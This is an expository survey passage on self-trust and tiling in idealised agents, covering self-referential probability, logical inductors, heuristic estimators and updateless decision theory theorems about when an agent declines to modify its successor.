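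Another defence appeals to betting. A bookmaker can sell an incoherent agent a set of bets that together are sure to lose. With π, however, even a coherent agent can be made to lose. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if π is true, at a price equal to its degree of belief in π. If that degree of belief is below 1/2, π is true, and the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent. If it is 1/2 or more, π is false, and the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket. The agent loses at least 1/2 either way. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet according to its degrees of belief in such cases, which would undermine the argument.

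Campbell-Moore argues against avoiding the problem by banning sentences like π from the language, because the restrictions that exclude them also make ordinary generalisations hard to express. A hierarchy of languages, each able to discuss only the probabilities in the languages below it, excludes π, and so does a notation in which "the probability of" can't apply to a variable that ranges over sentences. But neither can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something". Self-reference can also arise by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate named Smith who declares that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister will say today. If Smith wins, he has unknowingly spoken about his own statement. An agent that reasons about its successors needs such generalisations, and it can't always know in advance which of them will turn out to be about itself.

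Campbell-Moore's own proposal builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which starts from the truth values of sentences that don't mention truth, works up to sentences that do, and never assigns a truth value to the liar sentence. Similarly, her system gives some sentences about probability only a range of values, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. She restates introspection so that it applies only when it is *true* that φ has at least a certain probability. The restated principle is consistent with the laws of probability. Her system can also satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which Christiano's can't. However, a range of 0 to 1 gives little guidance to an agent deciding whether to build a successor.

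In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about sentences like π. These sentences resemble practical cases in which an agent's confidence helps determine whether the agent is right, as when a performer succeeds only if she expects to. An agent can suspend judgement about π without losing anything, but the performer must still decide whether to go on stage, and a parent must still decide whether to build the child.

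## Self-trust in agents that learn and maximise expected utility

A computable reasoner cannot give every theorem a high probability and every refutable sentence a low one, so at any time some of its beliefs will be wrong or undecided. It can still improve them, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a program that revises its probabilities day by day and comes to trust its own later beliefs. Trust in decisions is harder to obtain, because an agent might accept whatever its later self will believe and still want to change what that self will do. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) does not want to change its later self's decisions.

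### A market in sentences

A coherent probability assignment gives every theorem probability 1, so it cannot express uncertainty about the result of a specified calculation. But someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give "the digit is a 7" a probability of 10 per cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For each sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the share's price on day *n*. A separate process slowly lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. A trader is a polynomial-time program that takes the prices as input each day and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. The sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

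Suppose the market kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large *n*. A trader who sold one share for each *n* would pay out $1 about one time in ten and make an average profit of 10 cents a share. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. Only mistakes that an efficient program can find and profit from count against this reasoner, whereas the bookmaker in the usual defence of probabilism can exploit any incoherence.

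The program that sets the prices works like this:

1. For a single trader, it looks for prices at which the trader has nothing to gain. Imagine raising the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit.
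2. The program can find such prices only approximately. On day *n* it lets the trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to no more than $1 over all the days.
3. It combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader that would make unlimited profits if any of them could. It then sets its prices against this large trader.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, and the known bounds on how quickly its beliefs become good are poor.

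### Believing that PA will not fail

Recall that Con(PA, *k*) means that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most *k* symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA satisfies

*Pₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n grows*,

provided that PA is consistent. The function f can grow as fast as one likes. By day *n*, for large *n*, the inductor is almost sure that PA has no contradiction among proofs far too long for anyone to write down. To prove the same statement in PA would take at least some fixed power of f(*n*) symbols, but the inductor does not need the proof.

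An inductor over PA also comes to believe the corresponding statements about any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one that proves PA consistent, such as ZFC. If Pudlák's conjecture is right, a parent that relies on proofs cannot efficiently certify a child that uses such a theory.

For any sequence of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can write out, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the nth theory's inconsistency by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is enormously long. A policy of believing every theory consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would easily match the results above, but it would trust an inconsistent theory for as long as the contradiction stayed hidden.

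The inductor never becomes sure of the general statement that PA is consistent. PA refutes neither that statement nor its negation, and the inductor's limiting probability for any such sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, it still assigns positive probability to there being a proof of a contradiction whose length is a nonstandard number.

### Trusting a later self

A finite calculation produces each day's prices, so PA can express statements about them. The inductor learns to describe its own current probabilities, with errors that shrink to zero over any efficiently generated sequence of questions. This holds even for sentences designed to cause trouble. Let χₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". If the price on day *n* were noticeably below 80 cents, χₙ would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were noticeably above, χₙ would be false and they would sell. The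 price therefore converges to 80 cents, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. Christiano's assignment treats the sentence G in much the same way.

The inductor's beliefs about later days are what matter for self-trust. Let *m* be a day later than *n*, chosen by a suitable computable rule. One theorem states that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the value that the inductor expects, on day *n*, for Pₘ(φₙ). In other words, it does not believe that φ is unlikely while also expecting to find it likely tomorrow. The self-trust theorem is stronger:

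*Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ))*

Here Eₙ is the expected value on day *n*, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is not above pₙ, and rises gradually to 1 as that probability moves clearly above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

Suppose that pₙ is 0.95 and that the inductor gives probability 0.2 to the switch being 1 and 0.8 to it being 0. By the theorem, it now gives a probability of at least about 0.19 to φ being true and the switch being 1. Dividing by 0.2 gives a conditional probability for φ of at least about 0.95. So, given that its later probability for φ will be above 95 per cent, the inductor's current probability for φ is about 95 per cent or more, even if it is low without that condition.

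The switch has to be gradual because the inductor's later probabilities can be wrong in predictable ways. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's probability for φ on day *m* is less than 0.5". If that probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, and an inductor given this fact in advance would assign φ a probability near 0. A sharp cutoff at 0.5 would make the theorem false for φ. The gradual switch gives almost no weight to later probabilities that barely exceed the threshold. Given only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability of roughly 0.5.

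Löb's theorem does not rule this out. A theory that trusted its own proofs of 0 = 1 would have to prove its own consistency, but the inductor can satisfy the inequality for 0 = 1 by learning that its later self will not assign this sentence a high probability. A calculation can settle that for any particular day.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The trust is strong because it extends to beliefs that the inductor cannot yet predict. But like the theorem on bounded consistency, the self-trust theorem holds only in the limit, over a sequence of questions. On any one question on any one day, the inductor may be badly wrong about its later self.

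### Estimates that rest on arguments

A logical inductor can arrive at a good probability by trial and error, without an argument for it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look instead for a program that bases its estimates on arguments short of proof. Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number chosen at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs, although nobody has proved it.

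A *heuristic estimator* takes a statement and a set of such arguments and returns a probability. It always gives its best guess and changes it when somebody supplies another argument, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. An estimator might be able to trust itself where a theory cannot. It would need only a good argument that its errors are small on average, rather than a proof that all its conclusions are right, and it could later withdraw the conclusion that its errors are small.

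So far this is only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including respect for proofs and indifference to irrelevant arguments, and they know of no estimator that has them all. Even a good estimator would sometimes be certain and wrong. The argument for twin primes also gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimator's probabilities do not include the chance of discovering something like this. Christiano and colleagues also expect that some valid arguments will make an estimate worse. A parent with such an estimator could not assume that a child will be more accurate just because it has seen more arguments.

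### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

The self-trust theorem applies to sentences whose truth does not depend on whether the inductor trusts itself. An agent deciding whether to rewrite its code must compare what happens if it keeps choosing for itself with what happens if another program chooses instead. At most one of these will occur, so the agent gets no feedback about the other.

Suppose an inductor chooses between actions 0 and 1 each day. It estimates the utility of taking 0 today and then carrying on as itself, does the same for 1, and takes the action with the higher estimate. We can ask whether it would rather let some other program B choose for the next few days. Let B be an efficient program that produces its actions without looking at its surroundings. The argument that the inductor will keep choosing for itself has three steps:

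1. For one day, the inductor expects at least as much from its own action as from B's, because it takes whichever of the two actions looks better.
2. Suppose B has chosen for *k* days. On the next day the inductor will again take the action that then looks better, so it will then expect at least as much from its own choice as from B's.
3. The inductor now expects what it expects to expect later. So it already thinks that letting B choose for *k* + 1 days is no better than letting B choose for *k* days.

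The steps can be chained together for any fixed number of days, but only in the limit and only with an additional assumption. The assumption is that the utility the inductor expects from "whatever I do today" matches the utility it expects from the specific action it will take, even in histories where B chose its recent actions. The inductor rarely or never observes such histories, so it has little evidence about them. The argument also does not extend to an ever longer future, because each step is only approximately right and the errors can add up.

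The result does not apply to the agents in front of the button either. It requires that, for any margin of error, some finite number of early actions determines the utility to within that margin. The button fails this requirement because somebody could still press it later, however many days have passed without a press. The result also covers only programs that the inductor could run itself, and a successor worth building might be more powerful than those.

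An agent could sometimes choose at random to gather evidence about actions it does not normally take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, since it will eventually choose a terrible action. Random choices can also mislead the agent. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that tries to imitate it. The imitator cannot predict the random defections, so it cooperates when they happen. The agent finds that it does better by defecting and starts to defect deliberately. The imitator can predict deliberate defections, so it defects as well.

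### A maximiser that can copy better plans

In 2018, the forum contributor Diffractor tried to show that an expected-utility maximiser would choose another maximiser as its successor. The proof, in *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, makes four main assumptions:

- *Choosing in general is worth the same as the choice made.* The agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the specific action it will take. This can fail when a predictor punishes whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent picks heads or tails and loses if the predictor guesses its choice. It sees after each loss that the other side would have won, so it may come to expect 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, while expecting 0 from picking a side.
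- *The environment is fair.* Learning that the agent itself takes an action is not bad news about what that action will achieve.
- *The agent can copy.* It can work out the next move of any program it might become. Suppose the environment rewards a certain dance, and the agent isn't sure of the steps. If another program knows them and the agent can calculate its next step, the agent can just make that step. If it can't, it has a reason to become the other program.
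- *Trust survives new information.* Given some fact about its own action, what the agent now expects to expect later equals what it now expects.

Suppose the agent considers becoming another program, π. If it remains a maximiser, tomorrow it can copy π's move and appoint the successor that π would have appointed. Tomorrow's maximiser will therefore expect at least as much utility from its own choice as from π's. Since today's agent trusts that later estimate, it has no reason to prefer π. The same argument applies tomorrow, so each maximiser appoints another without knowing what its successor will choose.

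This argument explains well why an agent might leave a decision open, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. Diffractor called the last one false in general, but hoped it would hold when the later agent is certain to learn whether the condition is true. A commenter pointed out that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory cannot settle. Diffractor replied that the condition would have to be settled by the next day, and later became less confident in the assumption.

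The proof also needs exact equalities, which logical inductors provide only in the limit. Random exploration breaks the proof, because tomorrow's agent will sometimes take an action it considers worse. But without exploration, the expected utility of an action the agent never takes may be meaningless. Diffractor noted this conflict and was also unsure how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

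### Choosing as if in advance

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport leave out learning and give the agent a fixed probability distribution, its *prior*. They divide the agent into moments, and it makes one decision in each. One moment trusts another if, when it has the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to do so.

In the model, the agent receives an observation *o*, which includes anything it remembers, and chooses an action. A *policy* lists the action the agent takes for each possible observation, and each entry in the list is a *policy point*. Some actions modify the agent by forcing certain policy points to take particular values. Each of these actions has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. The *effective policy*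 is the list we get by replacing every modifying action with its double and writing in the forced entries directly. It produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

The agent follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In the standard example, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

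An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, compared with nothing for refusing. The updating agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays, which means its way of deciding does not tile. UDT keeps using its prior after it sees heads, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

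UDT comes in two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. UDT 1.0 chooses one policy point at a time:

*on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(u | I do a on observing o)*,

where *u* is utility and E is the expected value under the prior.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose green or red twice, and the second time it knows this is the second choice but doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to its other choice being green, it expects 10*q* dollars from green and 5(1 − *q*) from red. When *q* is below one third it chooses red, even though choosing green both times would earn more. UDT 1.1 compares policies that cover both choices, so it chooses green both times.

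### Two easy theorems

UDT 1.1 tiles if the environment is fair, which here means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. Any policy that modifies the agent then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which does not modify the agent. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this theorem unsatisfying. One maximisation fixes every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust its own later decisions. This violates the Vingean principle, and no realistic agent could plan for every observation it might make. UDT 1.0 is more promising because it leaves later choices open.

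Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 also assumes that the agent faces no coordination problem of the red-and-green kind. More exactly, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must look at least as good as the agent's own action when judged singly. By fairness, the effective policy is exactly as good overall as the agent's own, so its actions must look at least as good too. None of these actions modifies the agent, so UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer to modify itself. However, the assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The agent trusts its choices because the theorem assumes that it judges them well, and it does no reasoning about how it makes them.

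### The main theorem for UDT 1.0

The third theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose the agent observes *o* and can take an action *m* that modifies what it will do on another observation, *o′*. The theorem uses five assumptions:

1. *Limited self-modification.* Each modifying action changes exactly one policy point, and not its own. The action that it forces does not modify the agent further.
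2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Taking *m* is worth exactly as much as taking its harmless double, given that the agent would do the forced action on observing *o′* anyway.
3. *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the best pair of actions for *o* and *o′*. The agent expects at least as much from "on *o′* I do whichever action belongs to the best pair" as it does from the best specific pair it can name, provided that it responds to *o* in the best way. (Argmax is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)
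4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best for *o′* on its own also belongs to the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, although it need not know which action that is.

For the proof, let V(*a*) be the utility the agent expects if it does *a* on observing *o*, and let V(*a*, *b*) be the utility it expects if it also does *b* on observing *o′*. Let *d* be the harmless double of *m*, and let *c* be the action that *m* forces. In each maximum below, *a* ranges only over actions that do not modify the agent.

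1. V(*m*) = V(*d*, *c*), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(*d*, *c*) ≤ the maximum of V(*a*, *c*) over *a*, because *d* is one of the actions *a*.
3. This is at most the maximum of V(*a*, *b*) over *a* and *b*, because *c* is one of the actions *b*.
4. This is at most the maximum over *a* of what the agent expects if it does *a* and, on *o′*, does whichever action belongs to the best pair. This is faith in joint argmax.
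5. By action coordination, "whichever action belongs to the best pair" can become "whichever action looks best for *o′* on its own" without changing the value.
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do that on *o′*. The condition adds nothing, so the value is simply the maximum of V(*a*) over *a*.

So V(*m*) is at most the value of the best action that leaves the agent unmodified. The agent never strictly prefers to force its later choice, and the proof does not require the agent to know what that choice will be.

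Unlike Diffractor's argument, this one does not need the agent to learn anything between the two decisions or to work out what another program would do. Löb's theorem does not block it, because the agent compares expectations and never has to prove that its later reasoning is sound. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that probabilistic reasoning can allow this kind of self-trust, but he had no tiling theorem for it.

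### How much the agent must already know

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport present their theorems as sketches and criticise their own assumptions. They call the restriction to a single policy point severe. It excludes any rewrite that changes how the agent thinks in general, the kind that worried Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The model also requires that every modification be certain to work. They expect that later theorems can relax the single-point restriction considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn the value of a permanent change to infinitely many of its choices, because it never sees all the consequences.

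The proof also nests expectations, because the agent must estimate the utility of an action it describes as the one with the highest estimated utility. Its prior must therefore describe itself, which risks the paradoxes that Christiano's reflection principle avoids. The three authors suggest rebuilding the proof on that principle. This would make the proof more rigorous but still unrealistic, since no program can compute Christiano's probability assignment.

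Faith in joint argmax is the most troubling assumption. Suppose the agent will choose between two doors tomorrow, and expects a utility of 8 from the left door and 5 from the right. It hasn't worked out which door its own calculation will recommend, and it gives the right door a 30 per cent chance. If learning the recommendation would not change its estimate for either door, it expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 from leaving the choice open. Since this is less than 8, it would rather modify itself now so that it takes the left door.

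The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 8 from its later choice. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent does not have to predict its action, so the theorem technically satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent must either estimate the action's value as accurately as if it had predicted the action, or overestimate that value.

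The theorem also concerns only the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. If every agent in front of the button were certain that some later agent would press it, none would expect to gain from modifying the next agent, even if no agent ever pressed the button.

### Doing without omniscience

A more realistic theorem would apply to an agent uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport propose starting from logical induction, but UDT does not fit it easily because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent must be able to benefit from later thinking without giving up the commitments that make UDT tile.

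They illustrate their goal with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses. The agent should then estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal. In the other version, the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should then ignore the tosses it saw and always pay, because the coin is fair on average. UDT 1.1 gets both versions right, acting on the evidence exactly when the predictor's question takes it into account. They want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they do not yet know how to state this precisely.

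Sentence length is also a problem. An agent that keeps thinking can respond to its beliefs as well as its observations, so its policy must specify an action for each complete state of belief. But a sentence that lists all of an inductor's prices on a given day is much longer than any sentence that has a price on that day. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules to logical induction for these very long sentences. Martín Soto suggested another rule, that belief in a general statement should carry over to its instances, even very long ones. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that some combination of such rules would support a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0.

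*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed note on a personal website, claims some progress by weakening faith in joint argmax to allow the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, at step 4, so modifying itself can look better to the agent by at most the same ε. With the two doors, ε would be 0.9. The note then uses agents that learn from results which advice to follow, and argues that ε shrinks to zero on average as they gain experience. It treats the errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure similarly.

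The note's main remaining assumption is that the agent regards its choices on different observations as independent. Without this, the better of two actions can look worse. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 if the agent later chooses well and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better whichever later choice the agent makes. But if the agent expects to choose badly after the first action and well after the second, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8. The note includes a weaker condition that could replace independence, but it would no longer guarantee the best outcome. To keep that guarantee, the agent would have to explore, which brings back the dangers of choosing at random.

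*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses computability and does not assume an expected-utility maximiser. For an agent that adopts a modification only after verifying it, the paper constructs self-referential programs for which this check goes wrong. It concludes that better measures of improvement cannot fix this, and that the agent must instead restrict itself to evaluations of bounded length and a finite set of proposals.
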